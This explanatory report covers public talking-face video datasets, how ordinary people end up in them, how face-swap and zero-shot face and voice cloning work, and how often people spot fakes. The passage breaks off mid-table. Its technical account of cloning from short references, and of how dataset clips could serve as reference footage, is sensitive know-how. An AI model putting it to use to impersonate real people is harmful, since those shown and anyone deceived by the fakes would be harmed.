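# Deepfakes made from people in public video datasets: the risks to those shown, and what consent and dataset governance can prevent

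## What is a public video dataset, and how do people end up in one?

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with artificial intelligence so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. It copies the person's *likeness*, the features by which other people recognise them, which in video are mainly the face and voice. Deepfake systems were trained on recordings of real people talking, as were harmless tools such as those for film dubbing and virtual presenters. Many of those recordings come from *public video datasets*, which are collections of clips that researchers or companies have taken from openly viewable video, often on YouTube, and shared so that others can train or test AI systems. Some datasets contain the video itself, while others contain only links to the original pages and each clip's start and end times.

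Such a system can use footage of a person in two ways, which people often confuse. *Training footage* is the collection of clips from which a system learns how faces and voices behave in general, for example how lips close on a "p" or how a cheek moves in a smile. *Reference footage* is a picture or recording of one particular person that somebody gives to a finished system to copy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *X-Actor*, describe a system that uses both. They trained it at the Chinese company ByteDance on about 1,160 hours of footage of people talking. A user then supplies one portrait as reference footage, along with an audio clip, and the system produces a video of the person in the portrait speaking.

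Suppose a nurse gives a half-hour interview to a small health channel on YouTube. The nurse is the *person shown*. The channel is the *uploader*, which holds the account, chooses the licence and can take the video down. A university group that copies the interview into a collection is a *dataset maker*, a company that trains a system on the collection is a *model developer*, and anyone who later types a request into the finished system is a *user*. The nurse dealt only with the channel and did not choose the licence. Vloggers are usually both the uploader and the person shown, but in interviews, lectures and news reports these are usually different people or organisations.

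### VoxCeleb: starting from a list of celebrities

Whether the nurse's interview reaches a dataset depends on where the dataset maker begins. One of the best-known early collections began with famous names. Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman (2017), in *VoxCeleb*, wanted a large body of speech for speaker identification, the task of telling from a recording who is talking. The only free collection of this kind from ordinary media held 299 speakers, because people had labelled it by hand. The three researchers, at the University of Oxford, replaced the hand labour with a chain of programs:

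1. They took 2,622 names from an earlier face-recognition dataset. Its makers had picked people who were both among the most searched names in Freebase, an online database of facts, and in the Internet Movie Database. The names ranged from actors and sportspeople to entrepreneurs.
2. For each name, a program searched YouTube for the name plus the word "interview" and downloaded the top 50 results. The extra word made it likelier that the person would be talking, and kept out sports and music videos.
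3. A face detector found every face in every frame. Another program found the cuts between shots by comparing colours, and joined the detections into "face tracks", each of which follows one face through one shot.
4. A neural network called SyncNet measured how well the movement of each mouth matched the sound. This picked out which visible face was speaking and threw away dubbed clips and voice-overs.
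5. A face-recognition network, which had learned the celebrities' faces from Google image searches for their names, scored whether the speaking face belonged to the person on the list. Only high scores passed.

Nagrani and colleagues set the last two thresholds so strictly that the programs made no false matches on standard tests. As a result, the programs missed 39 percent of the true matches in the lip test and 27 percent in the face test. YouTube has millions of hours of video, so a dataset maker can lose that many matches and still have enough. The final dataset had 1,251 people, fewer than half of the original list, with an average of 18 videos each and 153,516 short stretches of speech in total. The group released the sound and video together, along with each speaker's gender and nationality, which they took from Wikipedia. They also pointed out that the method could be extended to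 any number of speakers because nobody had to watch the videos.

*VoxCeleb2* (Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman, 2018) started from more than 9,000 names and took the top 100 YouTube results for each. The final dataset contains 6,112 people in 150,480 videos, a total of 2,442 hours. It covers 145 nationalities, and 29 percent of the speakers are American, down from 64 percent in the first VoxCeleb dataset. The collection process also needed a step to remove duplicates, because the same interview is often on YouTube several times under different addresses.

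Neither collection was made for producing fake videos, though Chung and colleagues did list "visual speech synthesis" among the other possible uses of the data. The survey *What comprises a good talking-head video generation?* (2020) then used VoxCeleb2 as one of its two main test sets for systems that generate talking faces. This is typical of the field. According to the survey *From Pixels to Portraits* (2023), researchers designed many of the early audio-visual datasets for lip reading, speaker recognition or controlled emotional speech, and others later repurposed them for face synthesis. Celebrities whose interviews were used for voice recognition in 2018 therefore had the same footage used for face generation, without anyone collecting anything new.

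VoxCeleb spread so widely partly because it was free. *Benchmark Dataset Dynamics, Bias and Privacy Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research* (Rusti, Pnacek(ova) and colleagues, 2023) covers 671 speaker-recognition papers published between 2012 and 2021 at Interspeech, a leading speech conference. In 2020 and 2021, the first VoxCeleb accounted for over half of the test data in use. It displaced the telephone collections Switchboard and Mixer, whose collectors had recruited and paid the speakers. A university had to pay $3,850 for a subscription to the archive that held those collections. The Oxford group did not recruit the celebrities in VoxCeleb or obtain their consent.

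### SpeakerVid-5M: starting from the videos

The nurse could not have ended up in VoxCeleb, because no list of celebrities would have included them. Makers of more recent datasets often don't use such a list. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind X-Actor, built *SpeakerVid-5M* as material for virtual humans that can hold a conversation. The team, from Tsinghua University, the company StepFun and the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, selected 153,000 YouTube videos of two people in dialogue: interviews, news reports, seminars, television programmes, variety shows, debates and educational videos. The videos date from 2006 to June 2025 and total 64,386 hours. Anybody who appears in a suitable video could be included, so the nurse's interview would qualify if the picture were good enough.

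A program then cuts the interview wherever colour and brightness change abruptly, discards pieces shorter than three seconds and splits those longer than fourteen. A second program uses only the sound to mark who speaks when, which engineers call diarization. It labels each voice with a *speaker ID* and keeps the two people who talk most, here the nurse and the host. A third program draws a box around each person in each frame and crops the picture to that box, so a shot with both of them in it yields two clips.

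SyncNet, the same kind of lip check that the Oxford group used, then matches each voice to the box containing the mouth that fits it best. A face-recognition program checks these matches for mistakes. It turns each face into an *identity embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for different pictures of the same person. If a clip under the nurse's speaker ID has numbers closer to the host's, the program moves it to the host. SpeakerVid-5M uses face recognition only to check which clips from one video show the same person, whereas VoxCeleb used it to confirm that a face belonged to a known name.

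Quality filters come last. They remove clips that are too dark or too bright, clips that an image-quality model scores poorly, the 5 percent with the least data for their resolution, and clips in which the face or hands are blurred. They also remove clips where the speech recogniser had low confidence in its transcript, found that there was probably no speech, or detected a language other than the one on the video's label. About 14 percent of the raw hours remain, or 8,743 hours in 5.2 million clips averaging six seconds. The filters check only the picture, the sound and the match between them, not whether the people shown agreed, are adults or are known to the public.

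The release gives, for every clip:

- the identifier and web address of the source video, with the clip's start and end times
- the position of the person's box in the picture
- the speaker ID
- scores for lip match, sharpness and overall quality
- a transcript of the words, and a machine-written description of the person's movements and facial expression
- the positions of the body, face and hand joints over time

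Anyone with the address, the times and the box can download the original from YouTube and cut out the same clip with a short command. Zhang and colleagues supply code that links clips back into longer conversations.

The collection has 83,000 speaker IDs, which is not quite the same as 83,000 people, because the programs match voices and faces only within one source video. A talk-show host who appears in fifty videos may have fifty IDs. Unlike VoxCeleb, SpeakerVid-5M uses arbitrary labels as IDs instead of names. This protects the people shown less than it seems to, because the source video's web address leads to a page whose title or description often names the guest.

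People can enter the collection even without speaking. For a "listening" portion, Zhang and colleagues used the lip-match scores to find the silent person in a conversation, and paired that person's picture with the other's voice to teach virtual humans to nod and react. So footage of the host listening to the nurse's answers is training material too.

### Who is in the datasets

With this change of starting point, the datasets have grown and people no longer need to be famous to be included. For *TalkVid*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) downloaded more than 30,000 YouTube videos, totalling over 6,000 hours, and kept 1,244 hours of 7,729 speakers. They looked for genres with clear sound and a steady camera, such as lectures, technical reviews and professional vlogs. The two largest categories, by their own labels, are "Personal Experience" (474 hours) and "Vlogger/Creator" (358 hours),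 which together make up two-thirds of the footage. For *TalkCuts*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran keyword searches on YouTube for different kinds of public speech and gathered 507 hours of over 10,000 people in TED talks, stand-up comedy, lectures, interviews and talk shows. *AsymTalker* (2026), which presents a system for long talking-head videos (video of one person's face as they speak), adds its own collection of interviews, speeches, tutorials and vlog monologues from open video platforms.

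The table below compares the main talking-person datasets. Most of the figures come from the dataset makers' own papers. The AVSpeech figures come from a comparison in *SoulX-FlashHead* (2026) by Yu, Qiao and colleagues, who also built VividHead, the last entry. The CelebV-HQ figures come from *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), and the LRS3-TED figures come from the 2020 survey.

| Dataset | Year | Where the footage came from | People | Hours |
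|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb | 2017 | YouTube interviews with celebrities | 1,251 | 352 |
| VoxCeleb2 | 2018 | YouTube interviews with celebrities | 6,112 | 2,442 |
| LRS3-TED | 2018 | TED talks | over 5,000 | over 400 |
| AVSpeech | 2018 | web video | about 150,000 | 4,700 |
| HDTF | 2021 | YouTube talking-head videos | 362 | about 16 |
| CelebV-HQ | 2022 | web video of celebrities | 15,653 | about 63 |
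| TalkVid | 2025 | YouTube personal stories, vlogs, lectures | 7,729 | 1,244 |
| SpeakerVid-5M | 2025 | YouTube interviews, news, seminars, debates | 83,000 speaker IDs | 8,743 |
| TalkCuts | 2025 | YouTube talks, comedy, lectures, interviews | over 10,000 | 507 |
| VividHead | 2026 | five earlier datasets and web video | about 60,000 | 782 |

At least six of the ten datasets come from YouTube, and VividHead inherits footage from three of those six. The datasets have grown unevenly. AVSpeech already had some 150,000 speakers in 2018, so ordinary speakers were in the data well before the newest collections. HDTF is tiny, but developers still use it for its sharp picture. Footage per person also varies, averaging about 24 minutes per celebrity in VoxCeleb2, just under ten minutes per speaker in TalkVid and about six minutes per speaker ID in SpeakerVid-5M.

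It is harder to say how many of these people are private individuals. The genres suggest that many are, since interviews and seminars don't feature 83,000 celebrities, even allowing for people with several IDs. But datasets put a vlogger with two million followers in the same category as one with forty, and their makers record sharpness and lip match far more carefully than fame. It is safe to say that these people are less known than those in VoxCeleb, but anything more exact would be a guess.

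The range of people in these datasets has widened for a good technical reason. A system trained on a narrow range of people does worse on everyone else. Chen and colleagues, who built TalkVid, tested this by training the same model three times: on HDTF, on a 70-hour collection called Hallo3, and on a 160-hour selection from TalkVid that balances ethnicity, gender and age. They scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated frames are from real ones, so lower is better. For African speakers, the scores were 50.8 with HDTF, 48.2 with Hallo3 and 44.4 with TalkVid. For White speakers, TalkVid and Hallo3 scored about the same, at 40.7 and 40.9, and for Polish speech TalkVid brought no gain on this measure. The test clips came from TalkVid, though not from the part used for training, which probably improves its scores a little. Still, as expected, the broader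 data mostly benefited the groups that the older data neglected.

Making systems that work equally well for everybody can conflict with protecting the people shown in the datasets. Such systems need footage of every sort of person, and the cheapest way to get it is to collect more video of more ordinary people. Rusti and colleagues found the same conflict in speaker recognition. They recommended more representative datasets, but warned that pursuing them can increase the harm to citizens when the technology is used for surveillance.

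Children are in the data as well. The age labels in both TalkVid and VividHead begin at zero. The clearest figure comes from *DH-FaceVid-1K* (Di, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 1,200 hours of video showing more than 20,000 people, about 80 percent of them Asian, built to offset the shortage of Asian faces in other datasets. The team gathered interviews and vlogs from crowdsourcing platforms, with permission, and used an automatic filter to remove everyone who looked younger than 22. Yet their own statistics put minors at 15 percent of the dataset, or roughly 40,000 clips. About a quarter of the clips came from older public datasets and might have escaped the filter, but Di and colleagues write that these went through the same process. The filter may have missed many young faces, or the labels may mistake young adults for minors, so the team cannot show that it kept children out.

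Some video datasets are built by asking people to take part. The Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2020 competition to build programs that spot fakes, used over 100,000 clips of 3,426 paid actors, according to FairTalking-Bench. *A Camera-Native Talking-Head Video Dataset for Various Computer Vision Tasks* (2026) describes a dataset whose participants were recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies. Each participant recorded themselves in one of four set scenarios, such as reading a text aloud or behaving as if on a video call. The published dataset has 838 clips of 799 people. SpeakerVid-5M has more than six thousand times as many clips, and that scale is most of the appeal of taking video from the web.

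### Footage that passes from one collection to the next

People who appear in one dataset tend to end up in others. To build VividHead, for example, Yu and colleagues combined AVSpeech, HDTF, Hallo3, TalkVid and SpeakerVid-5M with other web video, removed duplicates, and cut more than 10,000 hours of video to 782. They then labelled the clips by gender, age, ethnicity and language. A vlogger who was added to TalkVid in 2025 may also have been in VividHead by early 2026, with an ethnicity label.

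A clip can also pass through several datasets. *TalkVerse* (2025), a set of 2.3 million clips totalling 6,300 hours, draws mainly on two earlier collections, OpenHumanVid and Panda-70M, the second of which is a general collection of captioned video. *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026), a system that animates an avatar from speech, uses 563,000 clips from the Panda-70M part of TalkVerse and another 610,000 from its own web collection. A person's clip that came from Panda-70M has then been through three collections, and each team has dealt only with the one before it.

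Each reuse can also add to what the data records about a person. *CapTalk* (2026) took 24,441 clips from TalkingHead-1KH, a dataset of about 1,000 hours of YouTube video under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on terms the uploader picks. *CapTalk* added to each clip a written description of the speaking style, an emotion label and numbers describing the head's movement in three dimensions.

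Developers keep using old datasets after new ones appear. *VidDub* (November 2026), a dubbing system, used 16,384 clips in one stage of training, including 5,174 artificial ones that its developers generated from written prompts. Most of the rest showed real people and came from TalkVid (3,450 clips), SpeakerVid-5M (2,587) and HDTF (2,070). Another 1,379 came from VoxCeleb2, eight years after its release and at least three years after the Oxford group took down the public download link. Footage of HDTF's 362 speakers has been used to train X-Actor, AsymTalker, VividHead and VidDub.

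Some developers limit which videos they add. AsymTalker, for example, excluded videos that were private, behind a login or paywall, or under an unclear licence. These limits respect the uploader's settings, but they would not exclude the nurse's interview.

Companies also keep private collections of video. The web part of the Kandinsky data began with 3.8 million videos that contained a face. For X-Actor, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance used 1,160 hours of video, and named as sources two public datasets, HDTF and CelebV-HQ, and "additional sources from online platforms". The two public datasets together hold fewer than 100 hours, so more than nine-tenths of the video must have come from platforms that the team did not name. The nurse could at least search a public dataset's list of links, if it had one, for the address of the interview, but a private collection offers no list to search.

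## How is footage of a person turned into a fake video of them?

Someone who wants a video of the nurse saying things the nurse never said can start from the YouTube interview alone. The method determines how much of the interview they need and whether they must first train a model on it. The early method needed long footage of each target, but current systems can work from one picture and a few seconds of sound.

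### One model for each face

The face swaps that made the word "deepfake" known around 2017 use neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from *training*. In training, a computer adjusts millions of internal numbers until the output fits a large set of examples. One network, the *encoder*, turns a picture of a face into a short list of numbers. Another, the *decoder*, turns that list back into a picture. The maker needs footage of an actor, who performs the scene, and of the target, whose face will replace the actor's. The actor and target share one encoder, but each has a separate decoder.

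In training, pictures of the actor go through the encoder and then the actor's decoder, and the computer adjusts both networks until the picture that comes out matches the one that went in. Pictures of the target go through the same encoder and then the target's decoder. With E for the encoder, Dₐ and Dₜ for the decoders of the actor and the target, and xₐ and xₜ for a picture of each, training aims at:

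Dₐ(E(xₐ)) ≈ xₐ  and  Dₜ(E(xₜ)) ≈ xₜ

Both decoders must work from the same encoder's numbers, so these numbers describe what the two faces have in common, such as head angle, mouth opening and lighting direction. The target's decoder learns what is specific to the target, such as the shape of the nose. To make the fake, the maker runs a picture of the actor through the encoder and then through the target's decoder. The result, Dₜ(E(xₐ)), is the target's face with the actor's expression, and another program blends it into the original frame.

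A decoder draws well only what its training examples covered. If the target never turns sideways in the footage, their profile comes out blurred or wrong. Makers therefore gathered hours of footage from many angles, trained for days, and started again for each new target. This method suited film actors and politicians, but it would have worked poorly on the nurse, who faces one camera for half an hour. Because the maker had to train a model on a person before faking them, the same footage served as both training and reference footage.

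### Separating the person from the performance

*Zero-shot cloning* needs no training for each target. Developers train a system once on footage of many people, and a user can then use a short sample to copy someone who was not in that footage. This works because the system takes two separate inputs. One sets who appears, and is either a reference picture or an identity embedding, the same kind of list of numbers used to match faces in SpeakerVid-5M. The other sets what the person does, and may be a recording of speech, a written instruction or another person's movements. *Vorch-Human* (2026) lists systems that accept pictures, voice samples, body poses or a mixture of these.

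*Talk Like You* (2026), which presents a talking-face system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, shows how the separation works. One program reads the reference picture and stores its colours and textures. It also marks the shape of the face as a set of points in space. The system then works out where those points should be in each new frame:

K = s · (K₀ · R + δ) + p

- K₀ is the position of the points when the target's face is at rest and looking straight ahead.
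- R is the rotation of the head.
- δ is the shift of each point that makes an expression, for example the corners of the lips moving apart.
- s and p are the size of the face and its place in the frame.
- K is the position of the points in the new frame.

The reference picture supplies the face's neutral keypoints (K₀), scale (s) and position (p). A network that converts speech into movement supplies the head rotation (R) and the changes in expression (δ). A final network warps the picture to match the moved keypoints and generates the video frame. The picture and the speech recording can be changed separately, so the same face can be shown saying something else, or a different face saying the same thing.

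Users can also add a reference video, and the system copies how the person in it moves their mouth when speaking, such as how far they open it on "bus" or stretch their lips on "leave". Without this input, many systems move everyone's lips in much the same way. Some earlier systems had to be trained separately on each person to imitate these habits.

To separate a person from a performance, a system needs examples of the same people doing different things. *Talk Like You* used pairs of clips from CelebV-HQ, a public collection of celebrity footage, with each pair showing one person. The system was given one clip as the reference and trained to reproduce the movements in the other. Training took only five days on a single consumer graphics card because *Talk Like You* reused the part of an earlier system that draws the picture and trained only the part that produces movement.

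*Avatar V* (2026), a report by HeyGen, which sells videos of talking avatars, describes the same idea at a far larger scale. HeyGen's researchers cut more than 100 million training clips from 50 million raw videos. They linked clips that show the same person in different settings, so that the model would learn to copy the face but not the setting. Labels such as the speaker IDs in SpeakerVid-5M make these pairs easier to find. Footage of the people in them trains the system to copy faces in general, even if nobody ever wants a fake of those people.

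A single picture shows the target from one angle, in one light and with one expression, so the system has to invent the rest. The teeth may be wrong, or the face may drift into somebody else's as the video goes on. Avatar V therefore takes a reference video, from a few seconds to several minutes long, and draws on all of it to generate each new frame. From a longer video it can also pick up the person's rhythm of talking and way of smiling. It needs no extra training for the new person. More footage of the nurse would give a better copy of the nurse's manner, but one still frame is enough to make a talking face.

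### How a model draws a person out of noise

Most current systems generate their pictures and sounds by *diffusion*. Developers take a real example, mix it with random noise, and train a network to recover the original. The version in *Talk Like You*, a close relative of diffusion known as flow matching, uses this mixture:

xᵤ = (1 − u) · ε + u · x₀

Here x₀ is a real sequence of face movements, ε is random noise, and u is a number between 0 and 1. The mixture ranges from pure noise at u = 0 to the clean original at u = 1. The network receives the mixture along with the speech and the reference, and estimates the clean original. After training on enough examples, it can start from pure noise and produce movements that never happened but fit the speech and the reference. Many systems remove the noise gradually, over dozens of steps, and work directly on compressed pictures or sound. *Talk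 Like You* generates only movements and needs one step, so it can produce 32 frames a second, faster than video plays.

A network may follow its reference only loosely and give a face or voice that resembles many people. Developers correct this with *guidance*, which exaggerates the effect of each input. Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, use a formula with a separate weight for the reference. Their model makes video and sound from a written description, and they added the ability to speak in a particular person's voice. At each step the network estimates the noise three times, and the system combines the three estimates:

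ε̂ = ε(none) + wₜ · [ε(text) − ε(none)] + wᵣ · [ε(text, reference) − ε(text)]

- ε(none) is the noise estimate when the network gets neither the text nor the reference recording.
- ε(text) is the estimate when it gets only the text.
- ε(text, reference) is the estimate when it gets both.
- wₜ is the text weight, which sets how strictly the result follows the description.
- wᵣ is the reference weight, which sets how strongly the result takes on the person's voice.
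- ε̂ is the combined estimate, which the system uses to remove noise.

The last bracket is the difference the reference recording makes, which is what sets this voice apart from other voices that could speak the text. If wᵣ is 0, the reference has no effect and the voice is arbitrary. If both weights are 1, the other terms cancel and ε̂ is the estimate with both inputs. Larger weights move the estimate further in the same direction. Suppose the three estimates for one point in the sound are 0.10, 0.14 and 0.16. With the team's usual weights, 5 for the text and 4 for the reference, the combined estimate is 0.10 + 5 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.38.

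Mikheev and colleagues got the best results with a reference weight between 4 and 6. Below 3, the voice came through too weakly, and above 7, the speech sounded less natural. The network can make all three estimates because the team left out the text in a random tenth of the training examples and, independently, the reference in a random tenth. The same arithmetic works for faces, with a portrait in place of the recording. Adjusting the weight changes the strength of the likeness without new training.

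### Copying a voice

Voice copying has changed in the same way as face copying. Early speech systems joined recorded fragments of speech and needed a new database of fragments for each new voice, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026). The survey describes two current ways to imitate a particular person. In *voice conversion*, someone speaks the words, and the system keeps their words and melody but changes the voice to the target's. In *voice cloning*, the user types the words. A *speaker encoder* turns a sample of the target's speech into an embedding, one network combines the embedding with the text into a description of the sound, and another turns that description into audio.

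Mikheev and colleagues give their model the reference recording in two forms. They place the recording, in compressed form, directly before the sound that the model is to generate, and hold it fixed while the model removes noise from the rest, so that the new speech continues in the same voice. They also compute an embedding of 1,024 numbers with a speaker encoder. One new layer of the network converts the embedding into two lists of numbers, γ and β, which adjust the model's internal values h for the new speech:

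h ← h · (1 + γ) + β

The team set this layer to zero at the start, so γ and β were both zero and the model behaved exactly as before. A fairly short period of further training then taught it to clone voices. For each training example, the team took two stretches of audio from the same clip, half a second apart, and used one as the reference for the other. Any clip of a person talking can be used this way, even if no one knows who the person is.

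Mikheev and colleagues found that voice clones became more similar to the speaker as the reference recording grew from about one second to four, after which the similarity levelled off. Below two seconds, it dropped sharply on one of the measures. The team suspects that the speaker encoder, rather than the generating model, fails on such short samples. Reference length was one of several questions they tested in 82 runs on part of their test set. The full set has 674 sentences for 30 native English speakers, who had recorded in studio quality.

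They measured similarity with speaker-verification networks, which other developers had trained to decide whether two recordings come from the same person. Such a network turns each recording into an embedding. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they have nothing in common. The score is not a percentage, and it depends heavily on the network. In the main test, the same clones scored 0.77, 0.87 and 0.94 on three networks. Different people can also score well above zero. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) paired each of 220 speakers with the most similar voice among the others, and these pairs averaged 0.6 on a fourth network.

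The four-second limit may be partly specific to this model, because its developers trained it with references of four seconds at most. Amateur recordings may also need to be longer than studio ones. But HeyGen's avatar system needs as little as ten seconds of speech, and *HeyGen Voice* (2026), on the company's later voice model, reports that current cloning systems generally need a few seconds. The nurse's half-hour interview is 450 times as long as the four seconds after which Mikheev and colleagues saw no further gain.

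The target of a deepfake therefore need not be in any training set. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 US residents recruited online, and the cloning company is unlikely to have trained on those voices. The researchers gave the company's service two recordings from each person and got back a voice that could read any text. Anyone can do the same with the nurse's interview, whether or not a dataset includes it. Models can sometimes also reproduce people from their training data, but zero-shot cloning does not rely on that.

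### Picture and sound together

Makers of fake videos used to clone the voice first, then animate the face to match. Many 2026 systems generate both at once. The model by Mikheev and colleagues handles picture and sound in separate streams that exchange information at each of its 32 stages, which lets lips and speech develop together. Most joint systems gave the person on screen an arbitrary voice, so the team added a voice reference. The model's cloned voices matched the speaker better than those of four speech-only systems and one other joint system, but it got almost 6 percent of the words wrong, compared with under 1 percent for the best speech-only systems.

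Commercial products accept much more reference material. ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) announced Seedance 2.5 at the end of July. From one request, the model makes up to 30 seconds of video with sound, twice as long as before, and users can extend this to several minutes. A request can include up to 30 pictures, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips, so it can combine a person's face, way of moving and voice, subject to any checks the service makes.

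Joint generation also removes some of the old signs that a video is fake. A cloned voice normally keeps the sound of the room and microphone from the original recording, so a voice copied from a phone recording still sounds like one when the picture shows a concert hall. The model in *HeyGen Voice* takes the speaker's voice from the recording, but takes the echo, background noise and manner of speaking from a picture of the scene and a written description. Its training data included recordings of the same speakers in different places.

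### How often people notice

Listeners often mistake a good voice clone for the person it copies. In one experiment by Barrington and colleagues, 304 people heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They were not told that some voices were artificial. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same person" about 80 percent of the time. When the recordings came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener gave that answer only 11 percent of the time.

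Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people whether single recordings were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. People did better with longer recordings and with unscripted speech. Older studies found higher rates. Sun and colleagues cite one from 2023 in which listeners caught 73 percent of fakes and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

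Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even less able to tell clones from real voices. They cloned the voices of 40 people from about four minutes of speech each and played the clones and real recordings to 50 British listeners, who called 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real recordings human. In a repeat with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70 and 72 percent. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which took away some clues. Listeners judged only about 40 percent of artificial voices that copied nobody to be human, so copying a real person seems to make an artificial voice more believable.

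The lowest score comes from *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), in which listeners heard the openings of scam calls and correctly judged whether the voice was human or AI 37.5 percent of the time. This result deserves little weight here because the study had only 22 listeners and 16 clips, and its artificial voices were stock voices rather than copies of specific people. The "human" calls were also read from a script by two hired speakers, and may have sounded artificial themselves.

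People are fairly good at recognizing older kinds of fake video. *Is this real?* reports an experiment in which 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2020 collection made with actors. The University of Florida (2026), describing what appears to be the same research, said that people judged about two-thirds of the videos correctly. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026) reports a small laboratory study of silent celebrity face swaps, in which participants took 26.7 percent of the fakes for real. The figure was 31.9 percent for celebrities they knew well, so knowing the face did not help. The same people identified human look-alikes 95 percent of the time.

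Newer fakes are much harder to spot. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, on silent five-second clips of people speaking. Half the clips were fake, and the volunteers could replay each one up to ten times. They caught 74.5 percent and 69.8 percent of the fakes in two collections made with older techniques, but only 52.6 percent in a third, made with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. They recognised real clips about equally well in all three collections, at 73 to 76 percent.

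Even the 52.6 percent is too favourable for the nurse's case. Most of the new generators worked from written descriptions of a scene and its speaker, so they showed a stranger of similar appearance. Only three also made clips from a frame of the real video, which is closer to a deepfake of a particular person. By the counts that Shykula and colleagues give, viewers caught 122 of 348 such clips, or 35 percent. They called one generator's clips fake 25.2 percent of the time, about as often as they called real clips fake (24 percent). The starting frames came from public video datasets, mainly OpenVid-1M, which has over a million clips, so a dataset made for training can also supply the reference footage.

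Some differences between these tests and ordinary life make fakes harder to spot in the tests, and others make them easier. The clips were short, and many had no sound or no picture, which removes clues such as a mismatch between lips and words. But a person who has to choose between "real" and "fake" is on guard, while somebody scrolling through a feed or answering the phone usually isn't. Hardly any of the studies used fakes of people the participants knew personally, so they offer little evidence about whether the nurse's colleagues would be fooled. The colleagues might notice an odd turn of phrase, or know that the nurse was elsewhere that day.

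In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brains responded differently to real and artificial voices after a short training course, but the listeners were no better at telling them apart. Detection programs are not dependable either. Shykula and colleagues tested nine, all trained on an older collection of face fakes. The best scored 69.7 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. After retraining on clips from one newer generator, it scored above 93 on three of the four commercial generators and about 70 on the fourth.

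People are also worse at recognising real recordings when they hear them alongside voice clones. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 human recordings in two of their tests. Listeners called 81 percent of them human when the other voices were stock artificial ones, and 62 percent when the others were clones.

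## Does being in a dataset raise a person's own risk of being faked?

Suppose the nurse finds the address of the interview in SpeakerVid-5M's list of links. Whether a deepfake of the nurse is now more likely depends on three chances, which multiply together:

chance of a fake = P(someone tries) × P(they get usable footage, if they try) × P(the copy convinces, if they have footage)

A dataset could affect these chances in four ways:

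- It can supply reference footage, which its makers have already cut, cleaned and labelled.
- It can improve a general system, which people then use to copy anybody.
- A system trained on it can memorise the person, so that a user gets their likeness without supplying a full sample.
- Researchers can pick the person out of it and make deepfakes of them, to train programs that detect deepfakes.

There is direct proof that people were faked because they were in a dataset, but only for research deepfakes. The evidence on other kinds of deepfakes is less direct, and for someone like the nurse it mostly suggests a small effect on risk.

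### Ready-made reference footage

SpeakerVid-5M has 8,743 hours of footage under 83,000 speaker IDs, an average of about 6.3 minutes per ID. In tests by Mikheev and colleagues, voice similarity levelled off at about 4 seconds of reference speech, so the average ID has some 95 times that amount. Some IDs must have far less than the average, and a talk-show host with fifty IDs has far more in total, but even a single clip of average length is long enough to reach the point where similarity levelled off.

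The clips are also convenient for fakers. Zhang and colleagues supply each one with a second soundtrack that is silent whenever anyone but the labelled speaker talks. They also score the sharpness of the face in every frame and note whether the person faces the camera or stands side-on. A faker could search the collection for a clean voice sample and a sharp frontal picture.

This saves less work than it seems to. Someone who wants to fake the nurse can search for the nurse's name on YouTube, find the whole half-hour interview in seconds, and easily cut out the host's voice with free software. SpeakerVid-5M has no names to search, so a faker would need to know the video's address already or compare a photo of the nurse with the faces in 5.2 million clips. That is possible with identity embeddings, but it takes much more work than a YouTube search. The VoxCeleb collections do identify people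 by name, but those people's interviews are easy to find on YouTube anyway.

The dataset matters more if the channel deletes the original interview. A dataset that contains only links then loses it too, but one that contains the video still has the nurse's face and voice.

Being in a dataset also matters more if the faker has nobody particular in mind. A scammer who wants a trustworthy face for a bogus clinic could browse VividHead by its age and gender labels, and anyone in the collection might turn up in the advertisement. A random pick from SpeakerVid-5M would have about a 1 in 83,000 chance of landing on any given speaker ID. The scammer could also have a system invent a face, which avoids the risk that a real person will recognise themselves and complain. There is little public evidence on whether scammers use research datasets.

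### A small share in a general system

These datasets are mainly meant to train general systems, and a better system makes a better fake of the nurse. But an average speaker ID accounts for only one 83,000th of SpeakerVid-5M, so if a system is trained on that dataset, its ability to copy the nurse comes almost entirely from footage of other people.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, measured this for voices. They trained VoiceBox, a zero-shot speech model, on 50,000 hours of English speech. They picked ten speakers at random, with an average of 20 minutes of recordings each, and set aside five minutes per speaker for testing. They then retrained the model from scratch without those speakers. The remaining 15 minutes per speaker is about one part in 200,000 of the training speech, an even smaller share than an average ID has in SpeakerVid-5M.

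They used both models to generate new speech from samples of the ten voices. A speaker-verification network scored how similar the result was to the real voice. For comparison, they ran the same test on speakers whose recordings were in neither round of training.

| Whose voice the model copied | Similarity, trained with the ten speakers | Similarity, trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| The ten speakers | 0.708 | 0.687 |
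| Speakers in neither round of training | 0.649 | 0.643 |

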